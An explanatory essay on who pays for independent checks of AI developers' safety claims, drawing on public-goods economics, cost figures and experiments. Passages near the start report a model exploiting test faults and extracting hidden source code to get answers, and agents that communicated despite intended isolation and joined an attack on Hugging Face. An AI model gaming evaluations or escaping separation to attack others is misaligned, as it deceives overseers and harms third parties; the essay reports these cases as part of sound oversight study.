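# Who pays for independent checks of AI developers' safety claims, and the free-rider problem

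## What checking a safety claim involves, what it costs and who pays now

A safety claim is a developer's published statement about what dangerous things its AI models can do, how they behave, or how well the safeguards around them work. Customers, investors, governments and the public rely on these claims, but few of them could test one, because the developer holds much of the evidence. Independent verification is a check of a safety claim by people whom the developer neither employs nor controls. The organisations that do this work call themselves evaluators, assessors or auditors, and are all called verifiers here.

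Checking a safety claim takes money, skilled staff and a lot of computing power, and many of the people who benefit pay nothing. Researchers and lawmakers disagree about whether enough checking will happen under this arrangement, and about who should pay if it won't. Some would leave it to the market. Others want donors, taxpayers, insurers or a common fund to pay, or want the law to require developers to pay.

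### One claim and its check

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the strongest of which is called Sol. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its testing of the models, states that none of them reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Self-improvement here roughly means the ability to do AI research and so speed up the development of later models. The threshold comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model's abilities call for extra safeguards.

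METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had examined Sol before the release and published its findings on 26 June (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and a "railfree" variant through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also provided a set-up guide and new answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR study.

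METR already had a test to use, a standing collection of more than a hundred software tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR hired professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on most of the tasks. METR then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a human expert needs. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

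METR estimates that running the test takes at least one to two weeks. Staff set up access, try the model on a small set of practice tasks, and choose the software that will give it tools and keep it working. Then they launch six runs of every task, about 1,000 runs in all. These could in theory finish in a day, but the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and runs have to be restarted. Programs and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review each flagged run before anyone computes a result.

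Sol's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated its cheating. The model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these measurements robust, so it relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol does not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement.

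"Critical" is a higher threshold than "High". The system card claims that Sol falls short of "High", but METR's conclusion would hold even if Sol had crossed that threshold. A reader who knew only that an outside group had tested the model for this risk could easily miss the difference.

Under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to mistake the exercise for formal oversight.

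Other checks involve hardly any testing of a model, so they use little computing power but a lot of expert time. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined that argument. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its employees, in which the most sceptical answer available to the crucial question was "<50% chance". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own earlier tests, and judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish the point. METR started the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, finished the text on 27 April and published it on 8 May.

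### Whose test it is

System cards tend to mix several kinds of test, but most of what they describe is the developer's own work. Its staff choose the test, run it and interpret the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as companies "checking their own homework" and points to that approach's poor record in other industries.

A developer can also hire outsiders, though not always to verify its claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists three uses of outside assessors. They may confirm the developer's results by re-running its tests or reviewing its reasoning, investigate the same question with their own methods, or provide extra expertise and labor. The last is closer to contracting than to checking, and a system card can cite it in much the same way as the others.

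Some checks are done by bodies the developer does not control. The clearest case is a government institute with its own staff and budget. METR is harder to classify because it takes no fee for its assessments but accepts free API credits and gets access at the developer's invitation. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that outside checks typically happen when a developer either opts in or commissions and pays for them, and that the developer controls the terms in both cases. Independence is therefore better treated as a matter of degree. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". Near the bottom, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the top it could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the upper two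 levels not yet feasible and place the best current practice at the lowest, so any price quoted today is for a fairly shallow check.

### What it costs

The most detailed public cost figure comes from an investigation after an accident. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the investigators used roughly $400,000 in API credits over six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR took no payment.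 The evidence included about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, too much for three people to read, so they had AI models do much of the reading.

The three investigators' time probably cost less than the computing. The Decoder reports that METR, in a separate study of AI research work, assumed a rate of $150 an hour for a skilled contributor. If all three worked full time for the four weeks between the agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and publication on 26 August, their 480 hours would cost $72,000 at that rate, less than a fifth of the computing bill. This rough estimate leaves out managers, lawyers and the engineers who built METR's tools, and people who can do this work might well earn more at a developer.

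The $400,000 also needs a caveat, because credits are valued at the price a customer would pay, and a developer's own cost of running the model is presumably lower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* makes a similar distinction about a theft that METR disclosed in August 2026. The $600,000 was the commercial value of credits that a developer had given away, not money METR had lost. If the developer's cost is indeed lower, it can supply the largest input to a check for less than any donor or government would have to pay, which may explain why free credits are such a common form of support. The theft also gives some idea of how much computing such work uses. The thief spent the credits over three weeks, and METR (2026) explains that its staff failed to notice partly because they were used to evaluations that process very large volumes of text.

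Routine tests have something like list prices. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's site, collected them in April 2026. Most of these tests measure general ability rather than danger, but the tests behind claims about dangerous abilities are built in much the same way.

| Test | What one evaluation covers | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One language model, questions in 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 in API fees |
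| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent, 50 programming problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent, general assistant tasks | $8 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent, 75 machine-learning competitions | $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent, replication of 20 research papers | $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine tests, one run each | $40,000 |

These prices give a rough range for the computing cost of a test like METR's. The leaderboard's 21,730 runs cost a little under $2 each on average, while a single attempt to replicate one paper in PaperBench cost about $400 in API fees. A thousand runs would cost about $2,000 at the lower rate and $400,000 at the higher. METR's tasks range from short to very long, so its bill presumably falls somewhere in between, but that range is too wide to be of much use as an estimate.

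Nearly all the prices in the table are for a single run, which gives little evidence of reliability. The article cites a test on which an agent's score fell from 60% on one run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. The best general saving in computing for agent tests is a factor of 2 to 3.5, whereas researchers could cut the computing for older question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order.

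Falling prices are of limited help to verifiers. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that an ability gets cheaper to run soon after it first appears, but verifiers want to know about new abilities while they are still expensive. The talk suggests that thorough and timely evaluation might cost on the order of millions of dollars a year. That is a modest sum for a company that spends $50 million to $100 million on training one model, but even one PaperBench run is a serious expense for a university group.

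### Who pays now

Developers pay for part of the outside checking of their own models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025), the company offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, as direct payment, subsidised use of its models, or both. Some decline it on principle, and no payment depends on the result. The statement gives no amounts, so the size of the fees remains unknown. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that a group of verifiers has proposed minimum conditions for independent work, which cover contingent pay, access and recusal. A ban on contingent pay rules out a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't restrict which assessor a developer hires next. Developers may soon be paying on a larger scale, since Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture to spin out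 a full-service evaluation practice.

Donors pay for much of the rest, including METR's staff. They also fund resources that many verifiers share. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate money, granted $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard of test results. The coalition, a research group with 400 members, has built a standard format for recording test results, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has adopted.

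Governments fund checks in several ways. Britain's AI Security Institute employs its own testers. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a team, built up since November 2023, that designs and runs its own evaluations and is among the largest in the world. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, from Oxford's AI governance researchers, lists the options for designing tests: a government can develop them itself, work with contractors, give grants to outside groups, or leave the job to the companies.

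Venture capital also funds some verifiers, such as Vals AI, a start-up that tests models on professional work. Investors expect a return, so a firm like this must eventually sell something, such as private testing or privileged access to results. It can give away some of its findings to build a reputation, but not everything it produces.

Nobody has established how much money each route contributes. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, comes closest. It traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for leading models to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, meaning that the developer ran them. The same few outside verifiers work with multiple developers, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. The verifiers' funding comes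 from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources that recur more often than they would if funding were allocated at random.

The 68% is a share of citations, so it counts an afternoon's run of a standard test the same as a month of expert work, and it doesn't measure developers' share of the spending. Because developers write the system cards, a check would not appear if the developer chose not to cite it or if an outsider carried it out after release. The map of funders includes only what verifiers and funders disclose, as the paper acknowledges. The 68% is good evidence that outside checking is a small part of what developers publish about their models, but weaker evidence of how much outside checking there is.

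### Which parts are public goods

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to stop people who haven't paid from using it. A flood siren is an example, because everyone nearby can hear it whether or not they paid, and one person hearing it doesn't make it fainter for anyone else. A resident who doesn't contribute because he expects the siren to be installed anyway is free riding. If enough residents do this, the town may end up with only one siren, even though a second would have been worth more to them together than it cost. This is underprovision, which means supply below the level at which one more unit would cost as much as it is worth to everyone together.

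*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should recognise the infrastructure for evaluating advanced AI as a public good and fund it like the national system of measurement standards. This description fits some parts of verification well. Once METR has published its finding on Sol, an insurer in Zurich and a ministry in Seoul can both use it without contributing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* lists venture capitalists, companies, government agencies and foundations among those who allocate money partly on the basis of test scores, and most of them can read a score without paying for it. The description also fits shared methods. METR has released its software for large-scale evaluations for anyone to use, and its *Progress Report* (2026) mentions at least one government unit among the users.

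A client who commissions a confidential report can keep others from reading it, so the report is not a public good and the evaluator can charge for it as a consultancy would. One investigation may produce both a confidential report and a public one. METR's private report to OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while OpenAI limited the public version to 30. A confidential check can still benefit people outside the company if the developer acts on it and releases a safer model.

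The inputs are not public goods either. A tester who spends two weeks on one model cannot spend them on another. METR cited limited capacity for having no published time horizon for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7 when it last updated its list. Anyone can copy test questions, but a question that has leaked into a model's training data no longer measures much, so verifiers keep their best ones private and give up some of the benefit of sharing.

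Results can also fail to become public goods through neglect. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer, a university group, an audit organisation and a journalist who each pay to run overlapping tests on overlapping models. Each publishes a single accuracy figure but not the detailed records that would have spared the next one the expense.

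## The argument that too little checking will be paid for

Sharing detailed records would spare these organisations the cost of overlapping tests, but it might also encourage free riding. Economists have studied that problem since the 1950s, and their argument, applied to AI, is that parties will buy less checking in total if they decide separately how much to buy than if they decide jointly. This can happen even when every party understands the risks and wants more checking than is being done, because each can still be right that paying for more would leave it worse off.

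### How much checking is worth its cost

A sandwich is worth buying if the one person who eats it values it above its price. Many people use the same unit of a public good, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. Paul Samuelson turned this observation into a formal condition in 1954:

MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = MC

Here n is the number of people. MRSᵢ, person i's marginal rate of substitution, is the amount of private spending that person would give up for one more unit of the public good. MC, the marginal cost, is the cost of producing that unit. If the left side is larger, people would gain from more of the good, and if it is smaller, they have too much.

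Suppose a published test costs $1 million and four insurers would each gain $300,000 from reading its results. Together they would gain $1.2 million, so the test is worth doing. But an insurer that bought it alone would lose $700,000.

Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, but says it holds only if the taxes that fund the good don't distort people's behaviour. A tax that discourages work costs society more than it raises, and the government should count that extra cost when deciding how much to buy.

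### What the parties buy when each decides alone

Samuelson's condition describes the best amount of a public good. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) gives the standard account of how much people actually contribute. Each party i divides its income, wᵢ, between its own spending, xᵢ, and a contribution to the public good, gᵢ, so that xᵢ + gᵢ = wᵢ. Contributions cannot be negative, and their total is G. Each party chooses gᵢ to maximize its satisfaction, Uᵢ(xᵢ, G), taking the others' contributions as fixed. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which no party could do better by changing only its own contribution. Under weak assumptions, there is exactly one such equilibrium.

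Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in their review of the theory, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, model how a party decides what to contribute. The party adds the others' contributions to its own income, works out the total contribution it would want on that budget, and pays whatever part of that total the others have not given. If the others have given enough, it pays nothing.

A worked example with five parties who benefit from published checks of AI models shows how large the shortfall can be. Total spending on checking is G million dollars, and party i values it at bᵢ ln G million dollars, where ln is the natural logarithm and bᵢ measures how much the party cares about checking. The values of b are 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2. Returns diminish because each doubling of G is worth the same amount to a given party (about $6.9 million to the first). The formula breaks down near zero, so it can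 only be used to compare positive amounts of checking.

With this formula, one more dollar of checking is worth bᵢ/G dollars to party i. A party that decides for itself will keep paying as long as bᵢ/G exceeds one, so it wants the total, G, to equal bᵢ.

| Party | b | What it pays, deciding alone | Value to it of one more dollar when G = 10 | Value to it of one more dollar when G = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
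| First | 10 | $10 million | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| Second | 6 | nothing | $0.60 | $0.24 |
| Third | 4 | nothing | $0.40 | $0.16 |
| Fourth | 3 | nothing | $0.30 | $0.12 |
| Fifth | 2 | nothing | $0.20 | $0.08 |
| All five | 25 | $10 million | $2.50 | $1.00 |

The first party pays $10 million and stops, because another dollar of checking would be worth only a dollar to it. The other four pay nothing, because they already have more checking than they would have bought for themselves. But another dollar of checking would be worth $2.50 to the five together. Samuelson's condition holds only at $25 million, where the last dollar spent is worth a dollar to the group. Going from $10 million to $25 million would cost $15 million and bring benefits of about $22.9 million. By deciding separately, the parties forgo a net gain of about $7.9 million.

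They could try to agree to share the $25 million in proportion to their b values. The first party would then pay the $10 million it was paying anyway and get two and a half times as much checking, but the other four would lose slightly. The second party, for instance, would pay $6 million for extra checking that it values at $5.5 million. If the first party paid $12 million instead and the others divided the remaining $13 million, all five would be better off. But the fifth party, whose share is now about $1.7 million, would gain even more by backing out. It would save its share and lose checking worth only about $140,000 to it, because the total would still be about $23.3 million. Each of the others has the same incentive to back out, so the agreement has to bind its members or make each payment depend on the rest, as refundable pledges do.

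The gap widens as the number of parties grows. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applies the same reasoning to the reliability of computer systems and finds that adding more identical parties raises the best total but does not change the actual total. If five more parties with the same b values joined the example, the best total would be $50 million, but the parties would still spend $10 million.

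The party that pays may also not be the one that can do the work most cheaply. Varian shows that the contributor is whoever has the highest ratio of benefit to cost. This could easily matter for AI, since a developer can probably supply computing to a verifier for less than a donor would have to pay. Suppose the second party could produce a dollar's worth of checking for 70 cents. Its ratio would be 6/0.7, or about 8.6, which is still below the first party's 10, so the first party would go on paying full price and the second would contribute nothing.

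Timing can make matters even worse. If the first party can commit in advance to paying nothing, the second will buy $6 million of checking rather than have almost none. The first party loses checking that it values at $5.1 million but saves $10 million, and total spending falls from $10 million to $6 million. A developer uses this strategy when it announces that it will not pay for outside tests because it expects a charity to pay. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009) reports a two-person experiment on this version of the theory. As predicted, total contributions were lower when people contributed in turn rather than at the same time. But some second movers punished a stingy first mover by giving less than would have suited them best, which pushed first movers to give more than they otherwise would have.

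A firm that makes tests to sell has a similar reason to stop investing too early. *The Benchmark Ceiling* models a producer that can collect only a fraction, α, of its test's value to society. The producer invests until α times the value added by one more dollar equals a dollar, but society would gain from further investment until the full value added falls to a dollar. In the five-party example, a producer that could collect 40% of the total value would also stop at $10 million.

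The paper adds that tests become less useful as AI models improve, because the models answer the easier questions correctly and those questions no longer distinguish one model from another. The producer must replace them with harder questions, which only scarce and expensive experts can write. Otherwise the scores become less precise. In the paper's formula, a test with half the validity has four times the random variance. However, rising costs do not by themselves make free riding worse. If the price of checking doubled in the five-party example, the first party would still spend $10 million and the best total would still be $25 million, though each sum would buy half as much checking.

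### Why a gift may add nothing

Suppose a donor outside the group gives $4 million for checking. The first party still wants a total of $10 million, so it cuts its own contribution to $6 million, and the total stays the same. This is crowding out, in which one party contributes less because another has contributed. The donor meant to buy more checking but has in effect given $4 million to the first party. Even a gift of $12 million would add only $2 million to the total.

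Crowding out is this complete in the example because a richer party doesn't want any more checking than a poorer one. In the general theory, an outside gift works like extra income, and a party would normally spend some of that income on the public good, so the total would rise, though by less than the gift.

Money that comes from the contributors themselves may not raise the total spent on checks. Suppose two foundations with the same tastes each give $3 million to a testing laboratory, and a change in the tax law moves $1 million from the first to the second. The first now gives $2 million and the second $4 million. The laboratory still has $6 million, and each foundation has as much left for everything else as before. Faias and colleagues prove that this holds for any transfer among contributors, as long as every contributor can still afford what they were buying for themselves. A tax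 on contributors to pay for the same checks would fail to raise the total in much the same way. Taking money from parties that were giving nothing can raise it, because they had no contribution to cut.

Real giving doesn't follow this pattern closely. Chung (2024), in *Differentiated Public Goods*, lists three findings that have been hard to reconcile with the theory for thirty years: many people contribute to public goods, they contribute a lot, and government money does not displace private money dollar for dollar. Chung's explanation is that people care about different public goods, so one contribution doesn't fully replace another. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors don't know one another's incomes, a dollar of public money can displace less than a dollar of private money, exactly a dollar, or more.

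Chung's explanation seems to fit AI well. Only one party pays in the five-party example, but donors, governments, developers and venture capitalists all pay for some checking of AI. They may all be paying because they want different things, such as public warnings, secret tests of weapons knowledge, or reports that will reassure a customer. If so, crowding out is most likely where a donor pays for something that a developer was about to buy for itself. A grant for a standard pre-release test might displace a good deal of private money, but a grant to study a harm that no developer was going to examine would displace very little.

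But when there are several public goods, voluntary giving typically produces the wrong mix of them as well as too little, as *Models with Two or More Public Goods* (Cornes and Itaya, 2004) shows. Suppose that checks for hacking ability and checks for harm to users' mental health each have a combined b of 25, so that each deserves $25 million. One party accounts for 10 of the 25 for hacking, while five parties account for 5 each for mental health. If the parties decide separately, they will spend $10 million on hacking checks and $5 million on mental health checks. Spending favors checks whose benefit is concentrated in one party, so checks for a harm that worries everyone a little get less money than their combined benefit justifies.

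### When one check would be enough

Some checks are all or nothing. If agents have broken out of a test environment, half an investigation may be of little use to anyone, and a second full one may add little to the first. Diekmann (1985) analysed this kind of situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. In the version that Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke set out, n players all learn of a task that needs at least one volunteer. Each volunteer bears a cost, c. If anyone volunteers, every player gets a benefit of 1. Otherwise, no one gets anything.

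Each player wants the task done but would prefer someone else to do it. Let q be the probability that any given player stays out. A player who volunteers gets 1 − c, while one who stays out gets 1 unless all the others stay out too, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. In equilibrium the two options must be equally good, because otherwise everyone would choose the better one. So 1 − c = 1 − qⁿ⁻¹, which gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c. The probability that nobody volunteers is qⁿ, or c raised to the power n/(n − 1).

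Suppose the check costs one fifth of what it is worth to each party (c = 0.2), so any party that paid for all of it would get back five times what it spent. With two parties, each declines to pay 20% of the time, and the chance that nobody pays is 4%. That chance rises to about 13% with five parties and about 17% with ten, and it approaches 20% as the group grows.

With ten parties, the same calculation gives about an even chance that two or more will pay for the same check, which wastes money. A field can therefore duplicate some tests while neglecting others.

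Diekmann compares the result to diffusion of responsibility, the psychologists' term for bystanders each leaving an emergency for someone else to handle. But laboratory groups of between 3 and about 100 people have not shown the steady fall in volunteering that the formula predicts, and *Let George Do It* notes that it is easy to find large groups that have overcome their free-rider problems.

The equilibrium also depends on the parties being alike and on none of them being the obvious one to act. If everyone knows that a particular organisation always investigates serious incidents, the others leave the work to it and exactly one check takes place. An established verifier can therefore solve the volunteer's dilemma by being known for the job, though it still needs someone to pay its staff.

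### Who gains from whose check

The developer of the model being checked has the most direct interest in the check. If a charity pays for it, the developer still learns about faults it missed and can cite an outsider's approval, though a bad result may embarrass it.

Checking one developer's models also helps its rivals. They can use a published method or a newly discovered weakness to test their own models, and a check that prevents an accident protects them from the public reaction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless AI developer could devastate the whole industry, and that each firm is tempted to cut corners because its competitors would bear most of the losses. The paper compares this to Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, and suggests that compulsory insurance might raise both developers' profits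 and public welfare by averting a similar disaster.

That argument gives rival developers a reason to contribute to a common effort, but their interest in any particular check is less clear. They may lose customers if a competitor gets a clean report and gain some if the report is damning. The contribution model assumes that every party wants more checking, which may not be true of rivals.

Brundage and colleagues say that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need reliable ways to verify that safeguards exist. A hospital choosing an AI model can use a report that another hospital commissioned, if the report is public. An insurer can use the same report to set a premium, but so can its competitors, so paying for the report is a poor investment for any one insurer. An investment fund, by contrast, can profit from learning of a serious flaw before the market does, so it has a reason to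 pay for checks and also a reason to keep the results secret.

In theory, donors should be among the parties most prone to free riding, even though they look like the most generous. A foundation that cares only about reducing danger is just as satisfied when another foundation pays. In practice, donors may also value the credit or the feeling of having helped, which they can get only from their own grants. States can free ride in the same way, because they also benefit from one another's work.

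Brundage and colleagues also want someone to assess the auditors themselves and publish the results, and they suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund the work. All four would benefit, and each could reasonably hope the other three will pay.

One party may care enough about checking to pay for it regardless of what the others do. Economists call a group with such a member a privileged group. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues suggest in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that powerful states could fill this role for AI safety. In the worked example, the first party fills it for checking. It pays for some checking but stops at the amount that suits its own interests, which was 40% of the best total.

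### Two other reasons for a shortfall

Free riding is easy to confuse with two other problems that also leave checking underfunded. The first is harm to outsiders. A developer that releases a dangerous model may bear only a small part of the damage, so it spends too little on checking even if there is nobody to free ride on. Suppose the public beyond the five parties would value checking at 15 ln G but has no say in what anyone spends. The best total is then $40 million. Even if the five overcame their free riding by forming a fund and paid the $25 million that is best for them, total spending would still be $15 million too low.

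The other reason is that developers know more about their models than buyers do. A single buyer might be willing to pay $3 million extra for a model that had passed a check costing $1 million. But if the buyer can't tell a real check from a worthless one, it won't pay the extra, and a developer that bought the real one would lose its $1 million. The problem is that the buyer has no reason to believe the check's verdict. Free riding plays no part, because there is only one buyer.

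Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe all three problems in a related setting, where businesses that use AI agents must decide how carefully to check the agents' work. One firm's checking produces precedents, tools and knowledge that help every other firm, but that firm bears the whole cost. Firms also escape much of the damage when an unchecked agent fails. And buyers who cannot tell careful work from reckless work tend to buy the cheaper kind. In the paper's equation, a single fraction represents the share of the social cost that a firm bears, and as it falls towards zero, so does the firm's effort. Using one fraction simplifies the mathematics, but it combines free riding with harm to outsiders, and the two may need different remedies.

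A fund that every beneficiary pays into would deal with free riding among its members but do nothing for outsiders. A trustworthy certificate would help uninformed buyers, and a developer might gladly pay for one. Liability for damage covers outsiders' losses, and in simple cases it can deal with free riding too. Varian shows that the party that can prevent a failure most cheaply should be fined the amount the failure would cost everyone else. If the first party in the example had to cover the other four's losses as well as its own, it would act as though its b were 25 and buy $25 million of checking.

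### What people do in experiments

Economists have tested the prediction that people will free ride many times, usually with students and small sums. *Public Goods* (Ledyard 1993), a survey of this research, describes a simple version. Four people receive $5 each and privately decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the person who gave it, so a selfish player gives nothing. If all four give everything, they each go home with $10.

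Contributions generally total between $8 and $12 of the possible $20, or 40% to 60% of the best outcome for the group. Some people give nothing, some give all $5, and others give part of it. Ledyard concludes that the theories of pure selfishness and pure cooperation are both wrong. He also warns that the results are fragile. Even the simple game involves at least a dozen design choices, such as whether players may talk and whether they can see who gave what, and for each one, at least one experimenter has found a significant effect.

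The theory is also weak on group size. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* summarises experiments by Isaac, Walker and Williams with groups of 4 to 100 people. When each dollar contributed returned 30 cents to every member, groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the best outcome than groups of 4 and 10. Contributors lost 70 cents on each dollar whatever the group's size, but in the largest group each dollar produced $30 of total benefit, and people seem to have cared about that. When the return was 75 cents, group size made no significant difference. So a check with thousands of beneficiaries may not be harder to fund than one with four.

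But contributions tend to shrink when the same people play the game repeatedly. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to people who are willing to cooperate but only partly match what they expect others to give. The average contribution therefore falls a little each round, which can happen even in a group with no outright free riders.

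Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found that punishment can reverse the decline. In their experiments, players saw what the others had given and could spend some of their own money to reduce a free rider's earnings. Without that option, between 53% and 75% of players gave nothing in the final round, and the rest gave little. With it, average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of what players had. When the option was available and groups kept the same members throughout, 82.5% of players gave everything in the final round. A purely selfish player would never pay to punish anyone, so the standard theory predicts that the option makes no difference.

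These results rule out the claim that nobody will pay for checking unless forced to. They are weaker evidence about how much companies will pay, because a manager who gives away $3 million, unlike a student who gives away $3, has to explain it to shareholders. Free riders also can't be punished unless others can see who contributed, which is often impossible in AI because many fees and grants are undisclosed. However, developers, funders and verifiers deal with one another repeatedly, and there are few enough of them for reputation to matter.

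### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchains test this argument with professionals and real money. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central authority. In Bitcoin, and in Ethereum as it worked in 2015, operators called miners race to add the next block of transactions and earn a reward. Miners are also supposed to check the blocks that others add, but they earn nothing for checking. A miner who checks a block full of heavy computation falls behind in the race, but one who skips the check risks building on an invalid block. Loi Luu and colleagues named this the verifier's dilemma in 2015. If enough miners skip the check, false entries can get into the ledger.

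Bitcoin had a similar problem in July 2015, when miners with roughly half of the network's computing power were adding blocks without fully checking the earlier ones. When one miner produced an invalid block, others built on it and lost their rewards once the rest of the network rejected that chain. These miners had money at stake and the means to check, but they preferred to rely on others to do it.

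The closest parallel in AI is probably the race between developers to release new models, in which a developer that waits weeks for an outside test gives its rivals that much time. Customers are in an easier position than miners, because they can read a published report, whereas each miner has to repeat the check. But a miner who skips a check and guesses wrong loses the reward, while much of the loss from a developer's skipped check may fall on other people. Luu and colleagues proposed limiting how much computation a block could require, so that miners would save very little by skipping the check. Cheaper tests would help in AI because developers would also save less by skipping them.

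### Which assumptions matter most

The 40% figure in the worked example assumes that the largest beneficiary holds 10 of the 25 units of value and that the formula is logarithmic. With that formula, the share of the best total that gets funded equals the largest beneficiary's share of the value. If one party held 90% of the value, it would fund 90% of the best total and free riding would hardly matter. If a hundred parties held 1% each, together they would fund 1% of the best total.

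The second is how quickly the value of further checking declines. In the example, doubling total spending halves the value of the next dollar. If that value declined more slowly, with the square root of the total, the parties would fund only 16% of the best amount. If it declined faster, with the square of the total, they would fund 63%. If the first $8 million of checking revealed everything worth knowing, the first party would pay for all of it and there would be no shortfall. That may be realistic for a routine test of a well-understood ability, but it is much less plausible for the search for unknown dangers, where another month of work could always turn up something new.

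Varian's comparison of different kinds of joint effort raises a further doubt, because the worked example adds everyone's spending together. If the industry's safety depends instead on its least careful developer, a firm gains nothing by being more careful than the worst of its rivals. When the firms are identical, the level of care that is best for each is also best for the group, however many firms there are. The danger is that they all settle at a low level because each expects the others to, so they need a common standard more than a subsidy.

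For published checks of a single developer's claims, it is more natural to assume that everyone's spending adds up, and in that case the size of the largest stake matters most. The developer most likely has the largest stake, since it has the most to gain from customers' trust and the most to lose from a disaster linked to it.

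## The argument that developers will pay for checks in their own interest

A developer may gain more from a check than the contribution model implies, because a favourable report also helps the developer sell its products. If an outside group confirms that a company's AI model resists misuse, the company may win a hospital or a bank as a customer, and its rivals gain nothing from the sale. This part of the benefit is a private good, so nobody can free ride on it. Makers of electrical goods have long paid Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety-testing organisation, for much the same reason.

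Software companies already pay accountants for a "SOC 2" examination of how they protect customers' information, and they show the report to buyers. Desai (2026), in *the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, describes a new service that combines this examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. She adds that executives choosing an AI vendor need to know who assessed it and what the assessment left out. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, so she has an interest in talking up the demand. But Schellman could not stay in business unless companies were willing to pay an outsider to vouch for them.

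A good report may also help a developer in court. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that outside audits would help courts tell a reckless developer from one that had a true accident. Cato, a libertarian think tank, generally prefers this kind of arrangement to government licensing.

### How silence could push developers into buying checks

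Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a stronger version of the argument in 1981. In their account, sellers will prove their quality even if buyers don't demand a check, as long as buyers assume the worst about any seller that could easily have done so and didn't.

Suppose developers' models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own model's score, but buyers don't. Buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect, so a model that everyone knew to be a 70 would sell for 70. A check is free and reveals the score exactly.

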